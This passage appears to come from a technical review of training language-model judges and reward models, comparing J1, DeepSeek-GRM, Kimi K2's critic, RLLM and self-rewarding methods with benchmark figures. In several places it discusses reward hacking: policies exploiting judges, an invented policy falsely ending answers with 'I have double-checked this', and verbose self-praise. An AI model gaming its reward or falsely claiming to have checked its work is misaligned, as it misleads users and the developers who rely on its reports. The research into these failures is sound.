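| PPE Preference | 10,200 | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 | Reference answers, tests and other checks from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following |
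| RewardBench | 3,000 | Labels in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 | Small differences in content, with differences in style as a distraction |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Correctness of GPT-4o's answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 | Whether the answer meets every constraint in the prompt |

A judge that guesses scores 50% on the first four. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders of the responses, so guessing scores 25%. The two halves of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) are the most informative about transfer. One measures agreement with checked answers and the other measures agreement with people, and both are large enough to show small changes.

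### Correctness rose more than agreement with people

A later version of *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a judge based on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The table shows accuracy before and after training for all three sizes. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the human-preference figures were calculated from the published overall scores, which are averages of the two halves.

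| Judge | PPE Correctness, before | After | PPE Preference, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | 54.7 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | 66.5 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 65.7 | 72.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The smallest judge improved about equally on correctness and human preferences. The two larger ones gained 10.3 and 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.3 and 0.4 on human preferences. With 10,200 pairs, sampling error alone is about half a point, so the larger judges' gains on human preferences may not be real.

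The larger judges may have improved little because they had little left to gain. People disagree about chat answers, and no judge can match votes that conflict with one another. The best PPE Preference score in the 2025 comparison was 68.3%, by a scalar reward model from DeepSeek, so a judge that starts at 66% may be close to the limit. Still, the scalar model has only 27 billion parameters, so a better score was clearly possible, and J1's training closed very little of the gap.

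Another possible explanation is the choice of training pairs. In the WildChat pairs, the worse answer responds to the wrong request, which a large model can probably detect most of the time without special training. Training on the WildChat pairs may not help much when both answers respond to the right request and a voter prefers one for its tone or choice of detail.

The category scores on RewardBench fit this explanation. The 70-billion-parameter J1's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.1% on ordinary chat but rose from 77.4% to 90.1% on hard chat. Much of RewardBench's hard chat category comes from LLMBar, an earlier test set in which many of the worse answers respond to a subtly different instruction. J1 was trained on pairs made in nearly the same way.

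These results cannot show whether training on checked mathematics improved the judges' agreement with people, because the 2025 paper includes no judge trained on only the MATH pairs or only the WildChat pairs. More than three quarters of the pairs came from chat, so even the small judge's 3.9-point gain on human preferences may have come entirely from those pairs. Training the 8-billion-parameter judge took eight GPUs, so the missing comparison would take little compute by the standards of the field.

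The evidence that skill carries over is better within checkable subjects. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 12.9 points on the mathematics part of PPE Correctness and between 4.7 and 6.9 points on each of the other four parts, which cover science, general knowledge, code and instruction following.

However, much of that improvement does not require training on verdicts. DeepSeek had trained models from the same Llama family to imitate 800,000 pieces of reasoning written by its R1 model. Used as a judge, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 71.1% on PPE Correctness, three quarters of the way from the original Llama's score to J1's. Being good at solving a problem apparently helps most in telling which of two solutions is right. But J1 used far fewer examples, and its lead was much larger on JudgeBench when the verdict had to hold with the answers in either order. There it scored 60.0%,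 against 46.0% for the DeepSeek model.

Whitehouse and colleagues also conclude that J1 is better than the full R1 model at judging tasks that no program can check. J1 beat R1 on RewardBench's hard chat and safety categories, by 6.5 and 5.5 points, but R1 scored higher on people's actual votes, with 68.0% against J1's 66.3%.

The training method mattered as well as the data. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with two rounds of DPO on fixed examples. At 70 billion parameters it reached 70.2% on PPE Correctness, so J1's reinforcement learning added 2.7 points. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 4.5 points higher than the untrained model, while EvalPlanner scored slightly lower than the untrained model. Small judges seem to benefit most from training on their own current reasoning.

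### Position bias and single-answer scores

When the untrained 8-billion-parameter model judged PPE Correctness pairs in both orders, its verdict changed with the order 44% of the time. Whitehouse and colleagues tried several remedies. They trained their main models on both orders, and in one variant they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. This *consistency reward* also discourages guessing, because two independent guesses are both right only a quarter of the time, and a judge that always picks the first answer is never rewarded.

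They also trained *pointwise* judges, which read one answer at a time and give it a score from 0 to 10. The training data did not include correct scores, so the judge scored both answers of a pair separately and received a reward of 1 if the better one got the higher score. The order of the answers cannot affect the scores, but the judge can give both answers the same score.

The next table compares these versions at 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts, excluding pairs where the judge changed its verdict or gave a tie.

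| Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Changed or tied (%) | Right when settled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, pairwise | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54 |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 62 |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 62 |
| Trained pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 59 |

The consistency reward made verdicts more stable, but the stable verdicts were no more accurate than before. The pointwise judge's large lead in the first column is hard to interpret because random guessing gives it a higher score. A pairwise judge that guesses is right in both orders 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that assigns random scores ranks nearly half of all pairs correctly. When it gave the two answers different scores, the pointwise judge was slightly less accurate than the pairwise judges.

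Pointwise scores are convenient for training a policy because ranking eight answers takes only eight scores, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts. Averaging several scores for the same answer also removes most ties. With 32 scores per answer, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge rose from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, slightly above the pairwise judge's 73.7% with a vote among 32 verdicts. Training one judge on both forms seems to improve both. In the 2026 version, the combined 32-billion-parameter judge scored 76.8% on pairs, versus 74.6% for a judge trained only on pairs, and was better than a purely pointwise judge at scoring single answers.

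Other changes to J1's reward made little difference. One variant gave wrong verdicts −1 instead of 0, which leaves every GRPO advantage unchanged because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group. It scored 6.3 points lower on FollowBenchEval and 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench, but these differences are probably due to chance. Gaps of this size between other J1 variants on these two small benchmarks are also weak evidence that one variant is better.

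### Judges that write their own criteria

Solutions to mathematics problems can all be judged by the same standard of correctness, but a condolence letter and a product description need different standards. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write suitable standards for each prompt before applying them.

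They first checked whether the choice of principles mattered. Gemma-2-27B, the model they built the judge on, ranked 59.1% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs correctly without written principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 68.0% when they kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict. Because this filter relied on knowing the correct verdicts, the experiment shows that useful principles exist but doesn't show that a judge can find them unaided.

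In the first of two training stages, the team sampled principles and critiques from existing models, kept those that led to the right verdict, and trained the judge to imitate them. They dropped pairs that the models always judged correctly. For pairs that were too hard, they put the right answer in the prompt and asked for a critique that supported it. The models sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, probably because they already had the answer.

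The second stage used GRPO. The judge wrote principles and a critique, then gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. It received +1 if the best answer had the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there was only one answer, its score had to match the label for the judge to receive +1.

The judge produces different principles each time it is asked, so its scores vary somewhat. Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 evaluations and added up the scores for each answer, which gives a finer scale than ten grades and bases the decision on many criteria. They also trained a *meta reward model* to predict whether an evaluation would lead to the right verdict, and discarded the half it rated least likely to do so.

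The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar reward model and a plain judge. The team built both from the same model as DeepSeek-GRM, using as much of the same data as each could use. RMB is another benchmark of helpful and harmless answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Plain judge | 83.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 58.8 |
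| DeepSeek-GRM, one evaluation | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 evaluations | 88.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 evaluations with filtering | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the best average, but the scalar model did better on both halves of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM combined 32 filtered evaluations. Written reasoning therefore does not guarantee a better match with people's votes or checked answers. Reinforcement learning contributed less than the design of the judge. It raised the average across the four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9, while removing the principles from the full method lowered it to 67.5.

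At about the same time, two other teams used reinforcement learning to build judges called RM-R1 and JudgeLRM. Like DeepSeek-GRM, which first imitates sampled evaluations, RM-R1 starts by imitating evaluations from stronger models. It also writes criteria for chat prompts. Whitehouse and colleagues state that J1 beats DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM with a tenth of the data, but the tables in their 2025 paper give figures only for DeepSeek-GRM. That comparison shows little about the training data because the two judges started from different models. Before J1 training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model already averaged 65.8% on PPE, while DeepSeek-GRM averaged 62.2% after its training.

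### A judge trained only on writing

The method does not need checkable prompts. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a judge entirely on preferences between pieces of writing. They wanted an alternative to scalar reward models, which had taught their policies habits such as adding long explanations of how well the text met the user's request.

The team started with about 30,000 writing pairs from the company's preference data. A scalar reward model scored both texts in each pair, and the team kept about 10,000 pairs in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other. This filter removed many careless labels, but it also removed close calls and cases where the scalar model disagreed with the recorded preference. The new judge therefore learned mostly from comparisons that were already easy for a scalar reward model.

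For the judge's initial training, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluate 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. Claude favoured the first text about 60% of the time. The team kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude's verdict matched the label in both orders. The pairs were relatively clear-cut, so the loss of half of them gives some idea of how hard it is to predict preferences in writing.

The judge was then trained with GRPO. It wrote principles and a critique, then scored each text from 0 to 10. It received +1 for ranking the pair correctly with a gap of at least two points, and −1 for reversing the order. Correct rankings with a smaller gap earned proportionally less, so scores of 7.0 and 6.5 earned 0.25. This pushed the judge to separate similar texts more clearly. Whenever the judge had been choosing the first text too often, correct verdicts for that text were given less weight.

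Jia and colleagues also changed how the policy uses the judge. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of texts, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference. Each of the others gets an advantage of +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. This avoids GRPO's problem with nearly equal scores, because the size of the gap between two texts no longer matters. They report that the policy kept improving and was more resistant to reward hacking than one trained with a scalar reward model.

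Writing-Zero uses the training method from mathematics but does not draw on mathematical knowledge. Its success would support training judges by rewarding correct verdicts, but it would not show that checked answers in mathematics help a judge assess prose.

### Judges that run code, and the judges of 2026

A program can count the words in a summary more reliably than a language model can. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a judge called TIR-Judge write and run Python code before reaching a verdict. If a prompt asks for fewer than 15 words, the judge can use code to count the words in a response. If two solutions to an equation differ, it can substitute both values into the equation.

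The training data contained about 26,000 examples from checkable and open-ended tasks. People labeled some examples, and for others a program compared sampled answers with a reference or a formal constraint. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict if it also followed the required format, wrote code without errors and ran it no more than three times. It received 0.1 for a correct verdict that failed any of these conditions, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

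For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge could earn the full reward only if it ran no code. The judge therefore did not have to learn for itself that code is little help in comparing two pieces of advice. The restriction may save computation, but it also keeps the judge from learning exceptions, such as advice that depends on a calculation.

In some examples, the judge had to pick the best of several answers. A guess is less likely to be right when there are more answers, so a correct choice is better evidence of sound reasoning. On RewardBench 2, which uses this format, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge scored 96% as high as Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025. It also outperformed reasoning judges four times its size on PPE Correctness.

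Xu and colleagues trained one version without any examples from a stronger model. They alternated between reinforcement learning and training the model to imitate its own successful evaluations, keeping the shortest or the one with the fewest runs of code. At 4 billion parameters, this version beat the one that first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.2%. Developers can apparently train a good judge from labels alone, at least for reasoning tasks, which the tests focused on.

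*J4R* (2026) also addressed position bias, using a version of GRPO that treats different orderings of the same answers as equivalent starting points. Its 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% and the next best small judge by 9%. On JudgeBench and a new benchmark for judging reasoning, it matched or exceeded larger judges trained with GRPO.

Among these judges, the 32-billion-parameter J1 has the largest published gains on PPE Correctness. Its average over PPE, RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval was 80.8, compared with 78.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 77.4 for OpenAI's o3. Both are 2025 models, and much stronger ones now exist. The untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 77.3, already about the same as o3. On JudgeBench, training raised its score by 0.6 points, or two pairs out of 350. A model that already reasons well has less to learn from this training than the older Llama models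 did.

### What a correct verdict verifies

Calling all these rewards verifiable is questionable, because on an open-ended prompt the program checks only whether the judge's verdict matches a label. The label may record a person's preference or, for a constructed pair, which answer the developer tried to make worse. Neither kind of label establishes which answer is better.

One problem is that some labels are wrong. An answer to an altered request may occasionally suit the user as well as an answer to the original, and the judge then loses reward for a reasonable verdict. If such errors are rare and follow no pattern, they mainly slow learning, as similar errors by a verifier do in mathematics.

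A narrow set of labels is harder to deal with, because every label in it can be correct. A judge can earn full reward on J1's chat pairs by working out which answer fits the request. In training, it never has to choose between two condolence letters that both fit the request, one warm and one stiff. More pairs of the same kind would not teach it to make that choice, and neither would longer reasoning, since the reward reinforces only reasoning that helps with the training pairs.

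A defender of constructed labels could reply that people's choices are also an imperfect measure of quality, because voters may reward length, confidence and attractive formatting. In J1's chat pairs, a language model wrote the worse answer to a real request and could make it just as fluent and well organised as the better one, so polish is a less useful clue than in human votes. Consistent with this, J1's 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench, where style is a distraction. Fitting the request is also part of quality, and weak judges often miss it. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 46.1% of the time before training, which is worse than guessing, and 80.3% afterwards.

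The reply is convincing for faults that a developer can produce on purpose, such as ignoring a constraint or answering a different question. It is weaker for qualities that nobody can reliably add or remove by rewriting a prompt. The votes in PPE Preference reflect both, and the two larger J1 judges hardly improved on it. Human labels cover more of what matters, but they bring back the cost and inconsistency that constructed labels were meant to avoid.

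The objection also matters when a developer uses such a judge to train a policy, because the policy will produce answers unlike any in the judge's training pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies can learn to exploit reasoning judges. RLLM, a follow-up to J1 that uses a trained judge to reward a policy, therefore samples the judge's training answers from that policy.

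## Updating the judge while the policy trains

A judge learns from a fixed set of answers, but the policy it scores keeps changing. After a few hundred training steps, the policy may be producing answers unlike any in that set, and the judge's accuracy on the old answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Developers can train the judge on the policy's own answers before the policy's training starts, or keep updating the judge during it. Some use a single network as both judge and policy.

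### Why a fixed judge goes stale

Suppose a judge correctly ranks 90% of ordinary pairs, but only 10% of pairs in which the worse answer ends with a claim that everything in it has been double-checked. If such pairs make up 2% of a validation set, the judge's overall accuracy is 88%, and the problem hardly shows. Policy training then makes the claim more common, because answers that include it earn more reward. Once half of the pairs are of this kind, accuracy is down to 50%, although the judge has not changed. Something similar probably happened to the small reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

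A policy can also improve beyond what its judge can assess. A judge trained on solutions with glaring algebra mistakes learns to spot glaring mistakes. When the policy stops making them, the judge scores all eight solutions in a group about equally. The ranking then depends on the judge's remaining minor preferences, which GRPO magnifies.

The judge needs labels for the policy's new answers, and people are too slow to supply them every few hundred training steps. An automatic checker is fast enough, but it can only label math and code. Its labels will keep the judge accurate on essays and advice only if what the judge learns from math and code carries over to them.

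### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a training loop that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built around this idea for K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The loop begins before reinforcement learning, when the developers fine-tune K2 on example answers and also teach it to judge, using public and in-house preference data. They call K2 in this role the critic.

During reinforcement learning, the policy works on both open-ended and verifiable prompts. For an open-ended prompt, it writes several answers, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The prescriptive rubrics forbid particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for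 specific kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, and the critic sets the weight of the rest.

For a verifiable prompt, a check determines the reward, and the developers also use the policy's answers to update the critic, so the critic keeps training on what the policy currently writes. The developers say this grounds the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data and lets progress on checkable tasks improve its judgment on tasks without a check. They do not report the loss, how often they updated the critic, or how they turned check results into training examples for it. One possible method is to reward the critic for correct verdicts on pairs of passing and failing answers, as in J1.

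An invented example shows how one turn of the loop could correct the critic. Suppose the policy has started to end its answers with "I have double-checked this", whether or not it has checked anything. A verifiable prompt asks when a borrower will pay off a loan, and the policy writes eight answers. Five end with the phrase, and four of those are wrong. The three without it are all correct. This gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs in which a wrong answer has the phrase and a correct one lacks it, and the critic prefers the wrong answer in nine of them. The checker's marks show that the critic was mistaken in those nine pairs, and the update makes it give the phrase less weight.

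The next prompt in the invented case is about whether to repair or replace an old boiler. One answer works through the running costs, and another gives only a recommendation and says it has been double-checked. Before the update, the critic would have ranked the bare recommendation first, but now it ranks the answer with the costs higher. The policy stops earning extra reward on either kind of prompt for saying that an answer has been double-checked.

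This works only because the same bad habit appeared in both places. If the policy had instead begun to end every short story with a tidy reconciliation, no loan calculation would have contained one, so the critic could have kept overrating such endings no matter how often the developers updated it.

K2's verifiable prompts cover more than mathematics and code. They include instructions with several constraints, and tasks in which every factual claim needs support from a supplied text. Skill at judging these could plausibly help with advice or summaries. But the developers rely partly on language models to check the instructions, and on a trained judge to check the factual support, so the "verifiable" data depends more on other models' judgments as its range widens.

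*Kimi K2* contains no ablation of the critic updates, so it doesn't show whether they helped. The finished model did well on open-ended tests. Its win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which a language model scores, was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for the best of six rival models. But the rivals differed from K2 in size, data and nearly everything else, so this comparison is weak evidence about the critic's effect.

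To measure the effect of updating the critic, the developers could train the same policy once with a frozen critic and once with an updated one. They could then compare how often each critic agrees with people's choices between answers that the policy gives to open-ended prompts late in training. A third run, in which the critic trains for just as long on checked answers from the starting policy, would separate the benefit of fresh answers from the benefit of more training. J1's two larger judges hardly improved in their agreement with people's votes, which gives some reason to expect a modest result.

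### RLLM: a judge trained on the policy's own answers

Researchers at Meta and two universities ran a more controlled test of fresh answers, though only in mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes their method, RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). They first use J1's method to train a judge to score the policy's answers, and the trained judge then supplies the reward for the policy.

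In the main experiments, the policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the judge started as the larger Qwen3-32B. The team chose problems whose answers are equations, sets, piecewise functions and similar objects, which rule-based checkers often fail to compare correctly. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the policy, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each one correct or incorrect. In a separate test on 168 difficult answer comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with people 95% of the time, so its marks were probably good but not perfect.

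After balancing correct and incorrect solutions, the team had 18,774 training examples. The judge read one solution at a time, without a reference answer, and received a reward of 1 if its score matched the mark. The policy then trained on 3,000 problems with the judge's scores as its only reward.

The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training with different reward models.

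| Reward model | Source of its training answers | Policy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, the best of three scalar models | – | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no judge training | – | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained as a judge | Qwen3-1.7B (the policy) | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no judge training | – | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no judge training | – | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 |
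| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Qwen3-1.7B (the policy) | 43.4 |

The 32-billion-parameter judge gave the best results when it had trained on the policy's own answers. Training on answers from Llama or Qwen3-8B made it a slightly worse source of reward than no training, even though both of the resulting judges had become more accurate on held-out answers from the model they trained on. The Llama answers were easier to judge than the policy's, and the Qwen3-8B answers were harder, so a mismatch in either direction seems to have been harmful. The team suspects that the judges' skill failed to generalise. Scoring all three trained judges on the same set of the policy's answers would test that directly.

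These differences are small, and each competition has only about 30 problems. Much of the trained judge's lead over the untrained judge comes from the 2024 HMMT, where its policy scored 33.3% and the untrained judge's policy scored 26.7%. Without that competition, this lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, while the lead over the two mismatched judges is still about 1.3 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training a judge on the policy's answers instead of another model's than for training the judge at all.

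Making the judge more accurate did not help the policy either. A version trained with access to the reference answer judged 92% of held-out solutions correctly, about 10 percentage points more than the version without it, but the policy trained with it reached 43.2%, almost the same as before.

A judge may help the policy mainly because it can score problems that checkers cannot. A policy trained with a rule-based checker on easily checked problems reached 39.6%. Replacing the checker with an RLLM judge on the same kind of problems raised this to 41.2%, and moving to harder-to-check problems raised it to 43.4%. The rule-based checker was nearly useless as a reward on the harder-to-check problems, and the policy trained with it there reached only 35.7%.

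RLLM addresses only part of the staleness problem. The judge trains on answers from the starting policy, and the paper describes no further updates during the policy's training, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. In its summary of the work, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, Meta states that it wants the judge's training data to be as close as possible to the policy's answers. Updating the judge repeatedly would serve that aim but would take a lot of compute, since training the judge took 128 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy.

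### The generator-verifier gap

The RLLM paper attributes part of these results to the *generator-verifier gap*, the difference between how well the judge can assess answers and how well the policy can produce them. The judge's scores can teach the policy to avoid mistakes that the judge recognises but the policy still makes. The scores give the policy little new information if both models have the same blind spots.

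Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on held-out solutions by 10 points. The same training barely improved a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that learned from its own answers. Both judges had good labels, supplied by GPT-OSS-120B, so the small judge probably failed to improve because it could not find the mistakes in solutions that it might have written itself. Its verdicts would then have been mostly guesses, and rewarding the correct ones would not have taught it to judge better.

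The two judges differed both in size and in whose answers they judged, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on another model's answers, or a 32-billion-parameter judge on its own answers, would help separate them. J1's 8-billion-parameter judge did improve with the same kind of training, so small judges can benefit from it, but that judge was nearly five times as large as the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

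Parameter count is a poor measure of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a judge without further training, raised the policy's accuracy by only half a point. Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller but reasons better about mathematics, raised the accuracy of an identical policy by 3.6 points.

A model can improve by judging its own answers, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In RLLM, the judge also reasoned before it gave a score, while the policy wrote its training answers without long reasoning, so some of the judge's advantage over the policy came from extra computation.

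Comparing answers may widen the gap further on open-ended tasks. The team had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own answers to real conversation prompts, again without training it as a judge. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.5% to 40.1% when it scored answers one at a time, and to 43.9% when it compared them in pairs. The team left training a judge for such prompts to future work, so RLLM provides no evidence that training on fresh answers improves a judge of open-ended writing.

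### One network that answers and judges

DeepSeek has taken self-judging further than the other developers discussed here. Its V3 model already gave itself feedback on open-ended questions. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model scored 87.0% on RewardBench with single verdicts and 89.6% with a majority vote among six, so combining verdicts made it a more accurate judge. DeepSeek used this voting when training V3.

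*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a policy that serves as its own generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek wrote rubrics for these tasks and stopped using scalar reward models. Reinforcement learning trains the same parameters to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores very robust and that a small, varied set of human annotations was enough. The paper does not explain how verdicts are rewarded, though agreement with those annotations is the most likely criterion.

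DeepSeek uses the joint training when it produces specialist models for different fields. The released model then learns from more than ten of these specialists by *distillation*. It writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next word closer to those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced the final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

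Sharing a network between the policy and the judge automatically solves one part of the staleness problem. If the policy learns a new technique for proving inequalities, the judge has it too, whereas a separate, frozen judge would fall behind. However, the judge no longer provides a fixed standard. When the average reward rises, the answers may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases. Under GRPO, leniency towards all answers does no direct harm because subtracting the group's mean removes it, but leniency towards one style of answer is harmful because it gives that style an advantage within every group.

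DeepSeek's description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge, frozen or updated. V4's developers may be right that the shared network scores better, but as with K2, we cannot tell from the finished model's performance. RLLM's discouraging result for self-trained judges may not apply to V4, because the larger V4 model has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B and may find faults that the small model misses.

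### Penalising right verdicts reached for bad reasons

Fresh data will not help much if the judge learns from it to rely on a misleading feature such as length. A judge that picks the longer of two answers will often be right if the better answers happen to be longer, but length no longer helps it choose once the policy writes only long answers. If the reward depends only on the verdict, this judge earns the same reward as one that read both answers carefully when they reach the same verdict.

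The Chinese company StepFun tried to address this in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Its judge compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and gives its confidence that the policy's answer is better. StepFun started from its fine-tuned model and trained it as a judge by reinforcement learning on preference pairs. It then added a second verifier, MetaRM, which reads the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's reward when faulty logic led to the right verdict. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model, MetaRM is used while the judge is still training, so it can change how the judge reasons.

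In StepFun's ablation, over 200 steps of reinforcement learning on an internal model, the judge with MetaRM gave results 0.5% to 3% better than the plain judge on every benchmark. This consistency is encouraging, but the smallest gains could be due to chance, and 200 steps is a short run. A judge that relies on length, for example, would do most of its damage later, when the policy had changed more. MetaRM is also a learned model, so it too may become less accurate as the judge's reasoning changes.

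### When a model confirms its own mistakes

A model that judges itself may reward an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19. Five attempts give 17, two give 19 and one gives 21. With no reference answer, a simple form of self-rewarding treats the most common answer as correct. Each 17 then gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77, while the two correct answers get 0 and an advantage of −1.29. The update makes the policy more likely to answer 17, so 17 is more likely to be the majority again next time. If all eight attempts eventually agree on 17, every advantage is zero and they provide no signal to correct the error.

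Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied this process with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems. They knew the right answers, so they could corrupt the rewards in controlled ways and vary one property at a time. More errors in the reward slowed learning and lowered the model's final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

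They also varied how closely the reward followed the policy's own predictions. A close link strengthened learning on problems where the most common answer was right, but made results worse where it was wrong. Self-rewarding can therefore look successful on average while entrenching the errors the model makes most consistently. In their actual self-rewarding runs, errors in the reward built up over time and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

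Most of the rewards studied came from counting answers. A judge that reads a solution may notice a faulty step even if most attempts contain it. Rewards from such judges followed the policy less closely overall, but they could still follow it closely on wrong answers. Wrong answers matter most for K2 and V4, because a judge is of little use to a policy if it fails on the policy's confident mistakes.

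Tan and colleagues address this problem by pooling the answers of several policies, so that no single model's confidence decides the reward. Their method also gives partial credit when the pooled answers disagree. It beat the best self-rewarding method they compared it with by 6.2%, and came within 3.6% of training with the correct answers. They finally merge the policies into a single model, so the ensemble requires extra computation only during training. The method's success suggests that much of the problem comes from relying on one model's opinion. But models trained on similar data can share mistakes, which pooling won't correct.

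K2 and V4 both supplement self-judgment with other evidence. K2's critic is updated with checked marks on the policy's current answers, which can correct the critic if the policy becomes confident in a wrong method for a certain kind of problem. V4 uses human annotations for its judge, but these will cover older answers unless the developers keep collecting new ones. Neither source directly corrects a verdict on a new open-ended answer.

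K2's rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward clear, decisive answers. Its developers acknowledge that the critic may therefore favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, and that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. Because the bias comes from the rubrics, it would affect a separate judge as well. Checked answers are a weak remedy because a mathematics problem has a definite answer, and confidence in it is often justified. If someone asks whether to leave a job, there is no reference answer to show that a confident reply was too confident. StepFun uses a separate rule to give overconfident answers zero reward whatever the judge's verdict, though this still requires a way to identify overconfident claims.

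## Splitting open-ended quality into points that can be checked

Training a judge on mathematics helps it assess advice only if the skill carries over. A developer can rely less on this transfer by splitting the assessment of an open-ended answer into smaller questions, some of which have definite answers. For example, a program cannot decide whether a medical answer is good, but it can check whether the dose is right, and a language model can look for a missing warning. Methods for splitting the assessment differ in how much they leave to judgement.

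### Free-form answers with a reference

Grading an open-ended answer requires the least judgement when someone has already written a correct answer to compare it with. Suppose the reference answer to an economics question is "demand falls only slightly when the price rises". The same answer could be worded in many ways that a text-matching checker would reject. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as a verifier, using verdicts from a larger model. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, the verifier classifies whether the two answers match.

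The reward can be the verdict, 1 or 0, or a *soft score*, which is the probability the verifier gives to "correct". Soft scores let GRPO rank two answers that would both have received a 1. But a score of 0.6 means the verifier is unsure, not that the answer is 60% right. A policy can raise its soft score by phrasing its answer more like a typical reference.

A single verifier worked across medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics without adjustment for each field. The 7-billion-parameter policies trained with it did better on free-form questions than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model ten times their size. These results measure the policies, and the verifier always has the answer key, so they are little evidence of how well it would judge answers without one.

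*RLPR* (2025) replaces the verifier's reward with the probability that the policy itself gives to each word of the reference answer. Both methods suit exam questions better than requests for advice, which rarely have one right answer.

### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

People can often explain what they liked or disliked about an answer even when no reference answer exists. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) turns these explanations into yes-or-no labels for individual principles. If a reviewer writes that some code works but lacks comments, the labels are "correctness: yes" and "inline comments: no". The reward model takes a prompt, one answer and one principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. Its score is log P(yes) − log P(no).

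The team at Nvidia started from 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written reviews of each answer. A language model listed the principles in each review and quoted the words that supported them. The team dropped principles whose quotation did not appear in the review, and those that the answer only partly met. It then kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the answer had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, at least two of the three volunteers agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time. Requiring reviewers to agree removes careless remarks, but also valid points that only one reviewer noticed.

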